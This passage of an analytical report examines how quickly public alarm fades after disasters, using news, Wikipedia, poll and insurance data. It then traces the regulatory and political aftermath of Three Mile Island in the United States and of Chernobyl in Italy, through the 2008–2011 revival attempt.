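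Smaller disasters usually leave the news within days. *How Loud Rumbles Hit Newsstands* (2026) grouped German-language articles about landslides around the world into 4,567 news events. The median event lasted one day on every continent, and most lasted no more than three, though a few held attention much longer. These typical figures are a poor guide to an accident like Chernobyl, which would itself be an outlier.

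Article counts also depend on where a disaster happens. *Identifying and Investigating Global News Coverage of Critical Events* (2025) cites earlier work on US media, which found that a disaster in Africa needed 40 times as many deaths as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage. Nor do counts distinguish between kinds of articles. In the articles on attacks that Lugos and Gruppi studied, "legislation" had become a prominent word by day 30, long after the number of articles had returned to normal. A half-life based on volume alone would miss this policy debate, which was still getting under way.

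A half-life is only one way to describe coverage. *The Newsworthiness of Brazilian Distress* (2026) lists several others, including how long an event takes to reach the news, how many outlets report it, how long coverage lasts and how often journalists return to it.

Search behaviour is closer to what the public is thinking about, since someone has to be curious enough to look. Many researchers use visits to Wikipedia articles as a stand-in, because daily counts are public and closely follow Google searches. Igarashi, Okada and colleagues (2022), in *A two-phase model of collective memory decay with a dynamical switching point*, followed English Wikipedia articles for 300 days after each of several kinds of event, including 43 aviation accidents, 34 earthquakes and 123 terrorist attacks. They found that one exponential curve was not enough and added a second, slower term:

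S(t) = C₁e^(−βt) + C₂t^(−α)

S(t) is the number of daily visits as a share of the peak. The first term represents people with a passing interest, who leave quickly, and the second represents people whose interest lasts. C₁ and C₂ set the size of each term. For aviation accidents, the median value of β, the first group's rate of decline, was 0.45 per day, so that group's visits halve about every day and a half. After about ten days, the second term is larger.

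From then on there is no fixed half-life. With the median α of 0.31 for aviation accidents, the slow part halves each time the time since the peak grows about ninefold. It would halve between day 10 and about day 94, and again by about day 875 if the curve still held that far beyond the 300 days measured. This long-lasting interest is small compared with the peak.

Igarashi and colleagues left out events whose page views peaked five or more days after they happened, so their results are weak evidence about stories that build slowly. Their model fits aviation accidents only slightly better than a sum of two exponentials (a median R² of 0.85 against 0.82, where 1 is a perfect fit). The data support a fast phase followed by a slow one much more strongly than they support any particular formula.

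The two-exponential version comes from earlier work on forgetting over years. The researchers distinguished communicative memory, which people sustain by talking, from cultural memory, which survives in records. They fitted the curve to citations of about 485,000 physics papers and 1.7 million American patents, and to the current online popularity of songs, films and athletes of different ages. The phase that depends on talk lasted about 5.6 years for songs and 20 to 30 years for biographies. For songs, films and athletes, they compared old and new items at one moment instead of following each one over time, so changes in taste or in who uses the internet could have affected the result. The same two-phase shape therefore appears on scales from days to decades, and nobody can predict from the shape alone how long people will remember an accident.

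News coverage follows a similar pattern. In *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021), West and colleagues averaged mentions of 2,362 public figures after their deaths. The short-lived part of the coverage fell below the lasting part after 14 days in the news and 18 days on Twitter.

Wikipedia page views miss people who worry without looking anything up, and they partly reflect news coverage. In a survey that Igarashi and colleagues cite, 30 per cent of Wikipedia readers gave the mass media as a reason for their visit. Page views can't measure the alarm that followed Three Mile Island or Chernobyl, because Wikipedia did not yet exist. They also give a skewed comparison between accidents. García-Gavilanes, Tsvetkova and Yasseri (2016), in *Dynamics and Biases of Online Attention*, estimated that an accident involving a North American airline drew about 50 times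 as many readers to English Wikipedia as one involving an African airline with the same number of deaths.

But they also found that the speed of the decline did not depend on the death toll, and that the first, rapid phase lasted about three to ten days. Published half-lives are not always comparable, because definitions differ. García-Gavilanes and colleagues define half-life as the inverse of the curve's slope, which on a natural logarithmic scale is the time attention takes to fall to 37 per cent of its peak, so their figures are higher than h would be.

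### What people do

Researchers can measure alarm by what people pay for, as well as through polls. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, the economist Gallagher (2014) studied Americans' purchases of flood insurance, which ordinary home insurance does not cover. Homeowners decide each year whether to renew. The federal government sets the price and does not charge more for a house because it has flooded, so a jump in purchases after a flood probably means people think another one is more likely.

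Gallagher compared communities before and after floods that led to a presidential disaster declaration between 1990 and 2007. Compared with the year before a flood, the number of flood insurance policies per person was 8 per cent higher in the year of the flood and 9 per cent higher a year later. It then declined steadily, and after nine years he could no longer distinguish it from the pre-flood level. He gives no half-life, but if the increase had shrunk to 1 or 2 per cent by the ninth year, its half-life would be between about two and a half and four years.

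The floods gave these homeowners almost no new information, since they already had access to detailed flood maps and decades of records. Gallagher concluded that they put too much weight on recent floods because they had forgotten older ones or had not lived there long enough to know about them.

Communities that the flood missed but that shared a television market with flooded ones also increased their purchases, by about a third as much, and the increase lasted six years. Within a television market, distance from the flood made no difference. A local news story that lasts for days can evidently change what people do for years.

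Insurance is an unusually clean measure, but it covers only some of the people at risk. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of flood-exposed properties in the United States have no flood insurance. People without it may be unafraid or unable to afford it. Gallagher's data are also annual, so they cannot show alarm that comes and goes within a few months.

After a reactor accident, people's behaviour can differ sharply from their opinions. Renn describes a West German survey after Chernobyl in which more than 70 per cent of people wanted to ban or freeze nuclear energy, but only 15 per cent were convinced that the fallout would harm their own health. Just over half changed what their young children ate. People in the areas with the most fallout seem to have changed their diets no more than people elsewhere. Judging German alarm by what adults did to protect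 themselves would have greatly underestimated the hostility to nuclear power.

### Typical rates, and why they vary

The table sets out what these studies imply for each measure. Several of the half-lives are calculations from published figures and are only approximate.

| Measure | Time for the rise to halve | Main evidence | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| News counts | One or two days | Lugos and Gruppi, 12 US events | Tone, and any shift from the event to policy |
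| Searches and page views | One or two days at first, then months or years | Igarashi and colleagues, aviation accidents | People who worry but do not search |
| "Most important problem" polls | No reliable figure for a single accident | Data grouped by decade | Anything below the top of people's lists |
| Repeated opinion questions | About three months to more than a year | British Gallup series; Hohenemser and Renn | Changes in opposite directions that cancel out |
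| Panels | No steady fall | Dutch panel after Chernobyl | People who drop out |
| Insurance purchases | Roughly three years | Gallagher, US floods | People who cannot afford a policy, and short-lived alarm |

The choice of measure matters for the hypothesis because it sets the deadline for institutionalising a restriction. By the news counts, attention returns to baseline in less than two weeks. Hardly any legislature passes a statute that fast, so nearly every law would count as late. By the British Gallup poll, about a tenth of the rise would have been left after eleven months, so a law that took half a year would count as early. Reactor accidents can also stay in the news far longer than a storm or a shooting. A fair test therefore has to measure attention to the particular accident, using a measure chosen before anyone looks at which restrictions survived.

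Even on one measure, the rate depends on what people thought before the accident. Drawing on polls after Three Mile Island, Hohenemser and Renn thought that supporters of nuclear power often wavered after an accident, then returned to their old view if the accident had not affected them personally. People who had been undecided were more likely to turn against nuclear power and stay against it. This explanation predicts that alarm after Chernobyl would fade slowly in Greece and Yugoslavia, where up to 30 per cent of people had no opinion beforehand, and faster in Britain, Finland, West Germany and the United States, where almost everyone already had one. They judged that their data fitted both predictions. Renn found a similar pattern after Three Mile Island. Opposition soon faded in Britain, France and West Germany, but in Italy and Spain, where many people had been undecided, opinion became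 more sceptical and stayed that way.

A town's population can also change after a disaster. In Gallagher's study, flood insurance take-up fell back quickly in growing towns, where many residents had arrived since the flood, and stayed high in shrinking towns. It looks as if the growing towns forgot because their residents had changed, although counties with more newcomers did not show a clearly different pattern.

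Other events also interrupt the decline. Within a year of Three Mile Island, support for nuclear power in West Germany was higher than before the accident, which Renn attributes to the Iran crisis of 1979. An exponential decay curve cannot describe that change because it never crosses the baseline. García-Gavilanes and colleagues found that their model sometimes failed when the recovery of an aircraft's black box soon after the crash brought readers back.

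A new accident can revive interest in an old one. After a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in the Alps in March 2015, killing 150 people, more readers visited the Wikipedia article on American Airlines Flight 587, which had crashed in New York in 2001. The articles on the two crashes did not link to each other. *Memory Remains* (2016) traces the increase over several days.

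## What did Three Mile Island change after the alarm faded?

Three Mile Island changed how Americans run and inspect reactors far more than how many they built. The main reforms that followed the accident of March 1979 were still in place forty years later. Public support for new reactors dropped immediately, recovered most of that loss by August, and then collapsed in the early 1980s, when the accident was no longer news. American utilities stopped ordering reactors after the accident, but they had nearly stopped before it.

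### The accident

The plant stands on an island in the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania and had two reactors. On the morning of 28 March, after a minor malfunction in Unit 2, a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped through it. No control-room instrument clearly showed the valve's position or the water level around the core. The operators worried that the system held too much water when it held too little, and their mistakes left the core uncovered. Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, gives the fullest account. He was the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, and the NRC sponsored the book, but he writes that it placed no restrictions on him.

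For several days officials feared that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode, and the governor advised pregnant women and small children to leave the area. Federal experts later estimated that nobody outside the plant had received as much as 100 millirems of radiation, a fifth of the annual limit for a member of the public. They expected about one extra cancer death among people living within fifty miles. Most later studies of local cancer rates found no effect, though a team at the University of North Carolina disputed that finding in 1997.

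A few days after the accident, the NRC estimated that 2 to 15 per cent of the core was damaged and that little or no fuel had melted. Engineers did not find strong evidence of melting until 1985, and they eventually concluded that about half the core had melted. The 1979 polls therefore recorded how Americans reacted to an accident that seemed milder than it was.

### An early recovery and a later fall

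The Harris polling firm regularly asked Americans whether they favoured or opposed building more nuclear power plants. A review of more than forty polls in Resources, the magazine of Resources for the Future, covers the answers up to January 1980. ABC News/Washington Post's *Opposition to Nuclear Power Spikes* (2011) lists the results of joint ABC News/Harris polls from 1979 and 1980 and of ABC's later polls. The table combines the two sources and shows the percentage in favour minus the percentage opposed.

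| Date | Lead of supporters (points) |
|---|---|
| Before the accident | 26 |
| 5 April 1979 | 10 |
| 15 April 1979 | 1 |
| 22 May 1979 | 10 |
| August 1979 | 19 |
| October–November 1979 | Below zero in two polls |
| January 1980 | 12 |
| November 1980 | 0 |
| April 1983 | −38 |
| January 1985 | −41 |
| May 1986, after Chernobyl | −59 |
| March 1990 | −54 |
| July 2008 | −9 |
| April 2011, after Fukushima | −31 |

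Support for nuclear power took more than two weeks to reach its lowest point that spring, although news coverage of a disaster usually peaks within days. Supporters' lead over opponents was 25 points below its old level in mid-April and only 7 points below it in August, which implies that the drop had a half-life of about two months. But in January 1980 the lead was 14 points below its old level, and a curve drawn from mid-April to that reading has a half-life of nearly eleven months.

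The two estimates differ because support fell again in the autumn. At the end of October, President Carter's commission on the accident published its report. It judged that the radiation would have a negligible effect on health but harshly criticized the industry and the NRC, and it presumably brought the accident back into the news. The Los Angeles Times (1994) quotes Alan Mazur, a professor of public affairs, who wrote that opposition to risky technologies "rises and falls with the volume of reporting". The swings of 1979 fit that description well, but the collapse of the early 1980s fits it only if coverage of nuclear power grew for some other reason.

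Americans' judgement of nuclear safety barely moved after the accident, while opinion about building more plants shifted sharply. In October 1978, 64 per cent told Harris that nuclear plants were very safe or somewhat safe. The week after the accident, 67 per cent did, although fewer people chose "very safe". Many who answered "somewhat safe" may still have been worried, since 41 per cent of Americans in another poll said the accident had deeply disturbed them.

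The size of the shift also depends on the baseline, and most of the turn against local plants seems to have happened before the accident. In July 1977, 55 per cent favoured a nuclear plant in their own community and 33 per cent opposed one. By October 1978 Harris had found opponents ahead by 56 to 35. In April 1979, after the accident, a New York Times–CBS poll repeated the 1977 question and found 56 per cent against and 38 per cent in favour.

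Analysts disagree about why support fell so far in the early 1980s. *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* (Bisconti, 2021) dates the drop to three years after the accident and argues that people no longer saw a need for nuclear power. It argues that Americans faced an energy crisis and the Iranian revolution in 1979, but by 1982 energy was no longer a major public concern and few people saw any reason to build plants. Bisconti is a pollster who tested reassuring messages for the nuclear industry in 1986, and this explanation suits the industry. But the review in Resources, written before the fall, also found that many people supported nuclear power because they thought the country needed it. The recovery in support peaked in August 1979, during a summer of anxiety about petrol supplies.

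Distrust may have mattered too. *Nuclear reactions*, a 1985 article in a policy journal, reported that public trust in the nuclear industry fell to an all-time low after the accident. The early 1980s also brought huge cost overruns, long delays and some shoddy construction, which could have put people off new plants regardless of Three Mile Island.

*Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, by the sociologist Eugene Rosa, says that Three Mile Island made the public ambivalent and that Chernobyl then turned the ambivalence into firm opposition. But *Pragmatic Concerns Fuel Nuclear Support*, a report on his analysis in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, says he linked much of the change to the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe in the early 1980s, and that Chernobyl had little effect. The ABC polls support parts of both accounts. Opponents already led by about 40 points before Chernobyl,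 so the ambivalence had ended by then. But opposition rose from 68 per cent in the first days after Chernobyl to 78 per cent three weeks later, and was still 76 per cent in 1990.

Accounts of polls by the firm Cambridge Reports conflict in a similar way. The Wilson Quarterly's *Atomic Energy, 1945-1985* reports that supporters led by 53 per cent to 29 just before the accident, and that opponents became a majority for the first time afterwards. The review in Resources found that supporters still led after the accident, by a narrower margin. Both can be right if the majority against new plants appeared after January 1980, as the ABC figures suggest.

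The early recovery and the later fall are therefore both real. The polls show a rebound by August 1979 and a lasting change between 1978 and 1983, though the accident doesn't account for all of that change. Its size is also somewhat uncertain, because ABC ran the 1980 poll with Harris and the 1983 poll without it, but a change of pollster could hardly explain a swing of 38 points.

Among people living within fifteen miles of the plant, approval of how the government had handled the accident fell from 69 per cent in April 1979 to 32 per cent the following March, even as national support for new plants recovered about half of its loss. In the meantime, the NRC had released transcripts of its confused discussions during the crisis, two inquiries had criticised it harshly, and engineers wanted to vent radioactive krypton gas from the damaged building. About 500 people packed a fire hall in Middletown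 to shout at NRC staff, while others who could not get in banged on the windows.

### Reforms within a year

Carter's commission, chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny, had six months to report. It concluded that the equipment would have kept the accident minor if people had not failed. Operators had received shallow training, and the companies and the NRC had ignored warnings. In 1977, a very similar accident had begun at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, but an operator stopped the leak in time. Neither the NRC nor Babcock & Wilcox, which designed both reactors, had made sure that other plants learned from it.

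Some critics wanted the commission to call for a moratorium on new construction. Its members considered a moratorium on construction permits, but the proposal narrowly failed to win a majority. By then the NRC had stopped issuing construction permits and operating licences while it decided which reforms were necessary. Carter supported the pause in December 1979 but urged the agency to end it within six months.

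The polls suggest that the public would have agreed with him. Between 67 and 75 per cent approved of a temporary moratorium until the safety questions were answered, but only 21 to 26 per cent objected to further licences if the government insisted on better safety standards. The pause was always meant to be temporary, and it gave way to new conditions for a licence. By the end of the 1990s, nearly all the plants that utilities had ordered before the accident and went on to finish had received a licence.

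The NRC made its simplest reforms quickly. It installed dedicated telephone lines between every operating plant and its headquarters, because communications had been very poor during the crisis. It set up an office to collect and analyse reports of problems from all plants, so that it would not miss another incident like the one at Davis-Besse. It also expanded a programme of resident inspectors, begun in 1977, until every operating plant had full-time NRC staff on site.

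The agency then required changes to instruments, hydrogen control, radiation monitoring and plant supervision. It organised this work in an action plan and listed the specific requirements for plants in NUREG-0737. Hardly any of this needed a new law, because the NRC already had the power to set licence conditions.

Congress and the White House were much less willing to change the NRC itself. The Kemeny Commission and the NRC's own special inquiry, led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin, both recommended replacing the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter's advisers thought a single head would make decisions more political, and the idea had no support among key members of Congress. Carter instead replaced the chairman and proposed to strengthen the chairman's powers. The single-administrator plan was not adopted, even though both recommendations came within ten months of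 the accident and the Kemeny report had revived public concern.

### The industry's own regulator

Utility executives realised that a serious accident at one badly run plant could ruin all of them. Within two weeks they had formed a committee, and in January 1980 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) opened with an annual budget of $11 million from the utilities. INPO sets standards, inspects and rates plants, and puts pressure on the managers of poor performers, which one scholar called "management by embarrassment". The executives also hoped that supervising themselves would keep the NRC out of their management.

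INPO's influence became visible in 1987, when inspectors learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania routinely slept on duty. The NRC shut the plant for two years, and INPO successfully pressed the company's board to replace its top executives.

INPO complicates the hypothesis that a restriction lasts only if a legislature or regulator formally establishes it before attention fades. No law created INPO, yet it has lasted for more than forty years. But it is a standing body with a budget and staff, which makes it more than a company's promise. Executives who ignored it would also still have had to deal with the NRC, which can close a plant, so it is hard to say how long INPO would have kept its authority alone.

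### Reforms that took longer

Emergency planning caused more trouble because it involved state and local governments. The NRC began writing new rules in July 1979. It decided local authorities should plan for direct exposure to radiation up to about ten miles from a plant, and for contaminated food up to about fifty miles. The harder question was whether a reactor could operate without an approved plan. If a plan was required, a state or county might block a reactor just by refusing to write it.

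Some members of Congress wanted the federal government to write plans for states that refused to cooperate. The Senate narrowly rejected this three times in July 1979, on the grounds that it would intrude on the states' traditional responsibilities. The NRC issued its rule in August 1980, seventeen months after the accident. Under the rule, the NRC would not approve a new operating licence without a satisfactory plan, and it told the owners of existing plants to develop adequate procedures.

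Whether the rule came before or after attention faded depends on the measure. According to Resources, the accident had receded from the headlines by August 1979. By that measure, the rule came a year after attention faded and lasted anyway, which would count against the strict form of the hypothesis. But on the Harris question, support for new plants had still not returned to its old level. The NRC had also started the process within four months of the accident, and an agency with a formal rulemaking procedure can continue it after news coverage fades, so starting early may matter more than finishing early.

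Other reforms took longer still because people disagreed about what to require. The NRC quickly tightened its licensing examinations for senior operators, but argued for much longer over minimum education requirements. People inside and outside the agency also disagreed over an attempt to define in numbers how safe a reactor should be.

The hardest restriction to end was the NRC's order keeping Unit 1 at Three Mile Island shut. The accident had not damaged Unit 1, which was shut for refuelling at the time. Its owner, General Public Utilities, asked within weeks for a prompt restart, but the reactor did not restart until October 1985.

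Part of the delay came from the courts, where a local group argued that the NRC had to consider the psychological stress a restart would cause. A federal appeals court agreed in January 1982, but the Supreme Court overturned the ruling in April 1983. The company's own misconduct also hurt it. Investigators found that staff had cheated on operators' exams, and the subsidiary that had run the plant pleaded guilty to a criminal charge over leak tests falsified before the accident.

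In May 1985 the commissioners voted four to one to allow the restart. Only about fifty people came to protest when the reactor started up, compared with at least 65,000 at an anti-nuclear rally in Washington in May 1979. The shutdown order had lasted more than six years, throughout the decline in protest. The licensing pause had a built-in end, but Unit 1 stayed shut until its owner could persuade the commissioners that it was fit to run a reactor. The case fits the hypothesis, although the company's misconduct and the lawsuits must have prolonged the closure.

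Walker credits the reforms as a whole with better performance. American reactors produced power 50 to 60 per cent of the time in the 1970s and 70 per cent a decade later, and industry-wide safety indicators improved steadily from the mid-1980s. The timing suggests the reforms helped, but operators also had ten more years of experience by then. No comparable group of American plants went without the reforms, so nobody can separate their effect from that of experience.

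### Did the accident stop nuclear construction?

*How we did not learn to stop worrying and love nuclear power* makes the common argument that the Three Mile Island accident halted the growth of the US reactor fleet and led to decades of stagnation. The dates appear to support this. The NRC granted no construction permits for decades after 1979, and by early 1985 utilities had cancelled 28 plants, some of them nearly complete.

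Hultman and Koomey point out in *Three Mile Island* (2013) that 40 per cent of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the accident. A longer version of their argument, Koomey and Hultman's *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* (2011), gives more of the data. Utilities had placed their last order in 1978, and they eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

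The main reason was that utilities had planned for demand that never came. Electricity consumption grew by about 7 per cent a year from 1960 until the early 1970s, but by only about 3 per cent a year after the oil shocks. Utilities normally keep 15 to 20 per cent more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 the margin was 35 per cent, and it stayed at 30 per cent or more until at least 1984. Reactors take years to build and cost a great deal before they earn anything, so they are a poor investment when demand is uncertain. Interest rates of up to about 20 per cent between 1979 and 1981 made them even less attractive. A 1978 law also opened the market to independent power producers, whose investors had to bear the risk of overruns.

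The other 60 per cent of cancellations came after the accident and could have had any mixture of causes, so the 40 per cent figure alone cannot settle the question. The new safety rules added significantly to the cost of plants under construction. Koomey and Hultman found that construction times rose sharply for reactors begun in 1973 and 1974, which may have been just far enough along in 1979 for the changes to be especially disruptive. They accept that the accident delayed some plants and made them more expensive, and that nobody will ever know exactly how much it was to blame.

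Their case is stronger for new orders than for plants already under construction. Orders had dried up by 1978, the year before the accident. Costs also rose and projects ran late in France, West Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. Three Mile Island probably ended some projects that were already struggling and made a revival less likely. Birkland's judgement that it had less concrete results than the *Exxon Valdez* spill is consistent with this.

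No federal law or regulation banned new reactors after the accident, though some states restricted them. The nationwide halt in new reactors lasted for decades mainly because few utilities wanted to build them, so it was not a restriction that outlasted public alarm.

### Opinion and regulation since the 1980s

For at least twenty years after the accident, Americans were much more willing to keep existing reactors than to build new ones. In a Gallup poll of April 1979, 65 per cent opposed closing all operating plants. In May 1986, just after Chernobyl, 54 per cent still opposed closing them and 41 per cent were in favour. The same distinction reconciles two polls from 1999. Rosa cites a March poll in which 60 per cent opposed building more plants. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* reported another in which only about a third opposed using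 nuclear power.

Opposition to new plants eased in the 2000s, hardened after Fukushima and then seems to have eased again. In Bisconti Research's *Record High Public Support for Nuclear Energy* (2022), 72 per cent of Americans agreed that the country should definitely build more plants in the future. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 33 per cent in favour that ABC found in 2011, because ABC asked about building "at this time", and people have long been more positive about nuclear power in the future than about a reactor now. A better guide is a question that Bisconti has repeated in the same form, on which alarm faded over decades. The share who gave existing plants a high rating for safety rose from 35 per cent in 1984 to 57 per cent in 2021.

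The reforms faced opposition as memories of the accident faded. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* describes how regulation and enforcement grew after 1979 and came under attack from a Republican Congress in the 1990s. Resident inspectors, emergency plans and INPO survived into the 2020s. Congress and the White House have since pressed the NRC to license reactors faster. This puts new pressure on the post-accident rules, which few voters are now likely to connect with Three Mile Island.

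Unit 1 ran for 34 years after its restart, until its owner closed it on 20 September 2019. Its licence was valid until 2034. Physics Today lists cheap natural gas and slow growth in electricity demand among the reasons for reactor closures across the country at the time. The company, now called Constellation Energy, plans to restart the reactor.

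## How did Italy turn alarm over Chernobyl into a lasting halt?

Italy gave up nuclear power through political decisions that took more than four years. Parliament froze the nuclear programme five weeks after the Chernobyl accident of April 1986. Voters struck down three legal provisions that supported the programme in November 1987, and the government closed the last two reactors in July 1990. Parties and governments turned the referendum into a halt. The vote itself banned nothing in Italy, though many people remember it as a ban on nuclear power. In 2009 parliament passed a law to revive nuclear power, but voters rejected the revival in 2011, and parliament did not try again until 2026.

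### A programme in difficulty

At the time of the accident, Italy had three reactors left, with a combined capacity of about 1,270 megawatts, and was building two more at Montalto di Castro, north-west of Rome. The last Italian reactor to start up was Caorso, in 1978, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Italy*, an industry profile.

Local governments were the main obstacle to new nuclear plants. In *L'ultimo respiro del nucleare italiano*, the historian Silvio Labbate (2025) describes how regions and municipalities kept refusing permits through the 1970s, despite two laws meant to speed up decisions. Opponents of nuclear power also used the 1976 chemical accident at Seveso to show what an industrial disaster could do. Cost was another obstacle, since under the energy plans of the 1970s a nuclear plant cost roughly twice as much as a fossil-fuel plant of the same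 capacity.

In January 1983 parliament tried to break the deadlock with a law that let a committee of ministers choose the site for a nuclear plant if the local authorities missed their deadline. The law also provided payments to communities that accepted a plant. These two measures became the main targets of the referendum campaign.

Opponents of nuclear power were organised well before Chernobyl. Socialist politicians proposed a three-year moratorium in early 1979, and the small Radical Party called for a referendum at the end of the 1970s. In 1981 the Constitutional Court rejected a request for a referendum. So the campaigners of 1986 already had allies in parliament and had learned which referendum questions the court might reject.

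### From petition to vote

On 8 May 1986, twelve days after the accident, campaigners announced that they would collect signatures for three referendums. They delivered about 950,000 on 6 August, nearly twice the 500,000 the constitution requires. *Sentenza 25/1987* (1987), the Italian Constitutional Court's ruling on the petition, records these dates.

Parliament moved faster than the petition, which had to go through the courts. On 3 June the Chamber of Deputies voted to block the energy plan approved in March, and the Senate followed on 12 June. The Chamber's motion committed the government to take no new steps until a national conference had examined the benefits and risks of nuclear power. This was only a pause, but no government could start a new plant while the courts handled the petition.

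The Constitutional Court allowed all three referendum questions in January 1987. The constitution forbids referendums on international treaties, and Italy belonged to Euratom, the European atomic energy community. The judges found that payments to Italian towns and the choice of sites were domestic matters, and that Enel, the state electricity company, invested abroad by its own choice and not under the treaty. The government raised no objection. The court might well have rejected a broader question about nuclear power itself.

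When the energy conference finally met in February 1987, environmental groups stayed away, most politicians ignored it, and the experts argued for keeping nuclear power. In April the Socialist prime minister, Bettino Craxi, resigned under a pact to hand over to a Christian Democrat. His successor lost a confidence vote within days, and Italy held an early election on 14 June.

An early dissolution of parliament suspends a pending referendum for at least a year. According to a bill in the Italian parliament's records, politicians forced the early election precisely to avoid the energy vote, but that is a partisan claim. Labbate's simpler explanation is that the Socialists and Christian Democrats were already quarrelling over who should lead. In August the new parliament passed a special law that allowed the referendum to go ahead in the autumn.

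Italians voted on 8 and 9 November 1987, more than eighteen months after the accident. If alarm had faded as quickly as it did in Britain, about 2 per cent of the original rise would have been left by then. At the slower average rate for the eleven countries that Hohenemser and Renn studied, about a third would have remained. Nobody can say which figure is closer for Italy, where the initial reaction was unusually strong and the campaign itself must have kept people thinking about the subject. But the signatures for the vote were in by August 1986, so opponents of nuclear power no longer needed the public to stay alarmed to get a vote, only to turn out for it.

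### What the three questions asked

An Italian referendum of this kind can only repeal a law or part of one, so campaigners have to find existing provisions whose removal would achieve part of their aim. *La Repubblica* printed the results the next day in *E'NATO IL SUPERPARTITO DI CHI NON VA A VOTARE* (1987), an article on the unusually low turnout.

| Question | What the law allowed | Share voting to repeal |
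|---|---|---|
| Siting | A committee of ministers could choose the site of a nuclear plant when local authorities missed the deadline | 80.6% |
| Payments | Enel had to pay towns and regions that hosted nuclear or coal plants | 79.6% |
| Foreign projects | Enel could join foreign companies in building or running nuclear plants | 72.3% |

The host municipalities of a 1,000-megawatt nuclear plant shared 12 billion lire for its capacity, and then half a lira for every kilowatt-hour it produced. A coal plant of the same size brought its hosts 8 billion lire.

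Turnout was 65.1 per cent, well above the 50 per cent needed for a valid result. Support for repeal was less widespread than it looks from the majorities. On the payments question, 4 million people, more than one in eight of those who voted, cast a blank or invalid ballot, according to Interior Ministry figures reproduced in doc.surf's *1987 Italian referendums*. The 20.6 million who voted for repeal were 44.9 per cent of registered voters.

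None of the results closed a reactor or made it illegal to build one. Enel could still have built a plant wherever the local authorities agreed. But local authorities had mostly refused before 1983, and the vote removed both the government's power to overrule them and the money that might have changed their minds. This made new sites very hard to find. It did not hinder the three existing reactors or Montalto, where work had begun in 1982, because they already had sites.

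The Socialists said openly that the vote was about safety, not whether Italy should have nuclear power. Labbate points out that the questions did not, and technically could not, ask voters to renounce nuclear power completely.

### From the vote to the closures

Arguments over what the result meant began at once. On 10 November two Green deputies called for an immediate end to all nuclear activity. Adolfo Battaglia, the industry minister, thought the meaning of the vote was open to dispute. His small Republican Party was one of only two parties that had not sided with the repeal campaign. Enel wanted to know who would reimburse it for the 6,550 billion lire that leaving nuclear power would cost it.

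At first the government suspended plans for further plants but meant to keep what Battaglia called "a limited nuclear presence" in research and production. Latina, the oldest reactor still in service, closed in December 1987, and work stopped on a new reactor at Trino. On 18 December the government won a confidence vote on this policy, although many Socialists in the coalition were unhappy with it.

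The compromise broke down over the Montalto plant, which was almost complete. Ministers had promised to decide by the end of January 1988 whether to convert it to gas. They let the date pass to avoid a clash with the Socialists, then decided on 10 March to resume work on the plant. The Socialists protested so strongly that the prime minister, Giovanni Goria, resigned the next day.

His successor, Ciriaco De Mita, kept Battaglia as minister but gave up nuclear power as a source of electricity. Battaglia's committee of experts had to rewrite its recommendations, but its final report in June 1988 still called nuclear power indispensable in the longer run. The new energy plan, which went to parliament in September, ended the nuclear programme except for research into safer reactors, and the government converted Montalto to gas. On 26 July 1990 the committee of ministers formally ordered the closure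 of all the plants, and Caorso and Trino never ran again.

Italy fits poorly with the hypothesis that a lasting restriction must take legal form before attention fades. The decisions that ended nuclear generation came two to four years after Chernobyl, long after any ordinary news story would have disappeared. The repeal of November 1987 came earlier, but it gives the hypothesis little support because it left the existing reactors alone. A more plausible defense is that the referendum created a second wave of attention and the 1988 plan followed within a year, though this stretches the idea of attention to the accident. As with the American emergency-planning rule after Three Mile Island, starting a formal procedure early seems to have mattered more than finishing it early.

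### Why the halt lasted

The halt lasted in large part because Italy closed its plants. Unit 1 at Three Mile Island could restart after six years because its owner had kept it in working order. After 1990 Italy had no reactor in service and no plant under construction, and its fuel factories were closing. In 1999 the government set up a state company, Sogin, to dismantle the old plants and manage their waste. A government that wanted nuclear power back would need new sites, a new regulator, trained staff and investors willing to wait a decade or more for a return.

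Party positions mattered most at the beginning. Wilko Graf von Hardenberg, in an essay for the Environment & Society Portal, notes that the Socialists and Communists had traditionally favoured nuclear power but backed the campaign after Chernobyl. The Christian Democrats feared losing votes and left the matter to individual conscience. He thinks most parties put immediate political gain ahead of weighing the risks and benefits. Labbate reaches a similar judgement, and adds that some politicians hoped to return to nuclear power with safer reactors within a few years.

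But parties cannot explain the later years. The Socialists and the Christian Democrats both collapsed in the early 1990s, and the halt outlived them.

After the popular vote, opponents could accuse any minister who proposed a reactor of overruling the people, an argument that had little to do with the vote's exact wording. Campaigners still make this case, and sometimes overstate it. Alfiero Grandi (2026), in *Nucleare*, says that a majority of all registered voters backed repeal in 1987, but the figures on the payments question contradict this. He also cites a 2012 Constitutional Court ruling that, on his reading, forbids parliament to bring back a law that voters have repealed unless the political situation has changed, with no time limit. The ruling came 25 years after the first referendum, so it cannot explain why earlier governments were cautious.

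Of the repeals Italians voted for, the one on Enel's foreign projects was the most direct prohibition, and it was the first to lose its effect. A 2004 law opened the way to joint ventures with foreign companies in nuclear plants. That year Enel, by then a company with private shareholders, bought two-thirds of Slovakia's main electricity producer, along with four reactors. Three years later it took a 12.5 per cent share in a new French reactor. Few Italian voters had any reason to notice, since no town in Italy had to host the plants.

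### The revival of 2008–2011

In May 2008 Silvio Berlusconi's new government announced that it would start building nuclear plants within five years. A law of July 2009 aimed for a quarter of Italy's electricity to come from nuclear power by 2030. Enel and the French company EDF formed a joint venture to study at least four large reactors, and expected the first to be running in 2020.

The plan brought back much of what voters had removed in 1987. Host communities would again receive money, this time €3,000 a year for each megawatt under construction and 40 cents for each megawatt-hour produced. Three southern regions banned nuclear plants on their territory, but the Constitutional Court overturned the bans in November 2010. The government promised to involve local authorities in choosing sites, but regions could no longer refuse plants simply by banning them.

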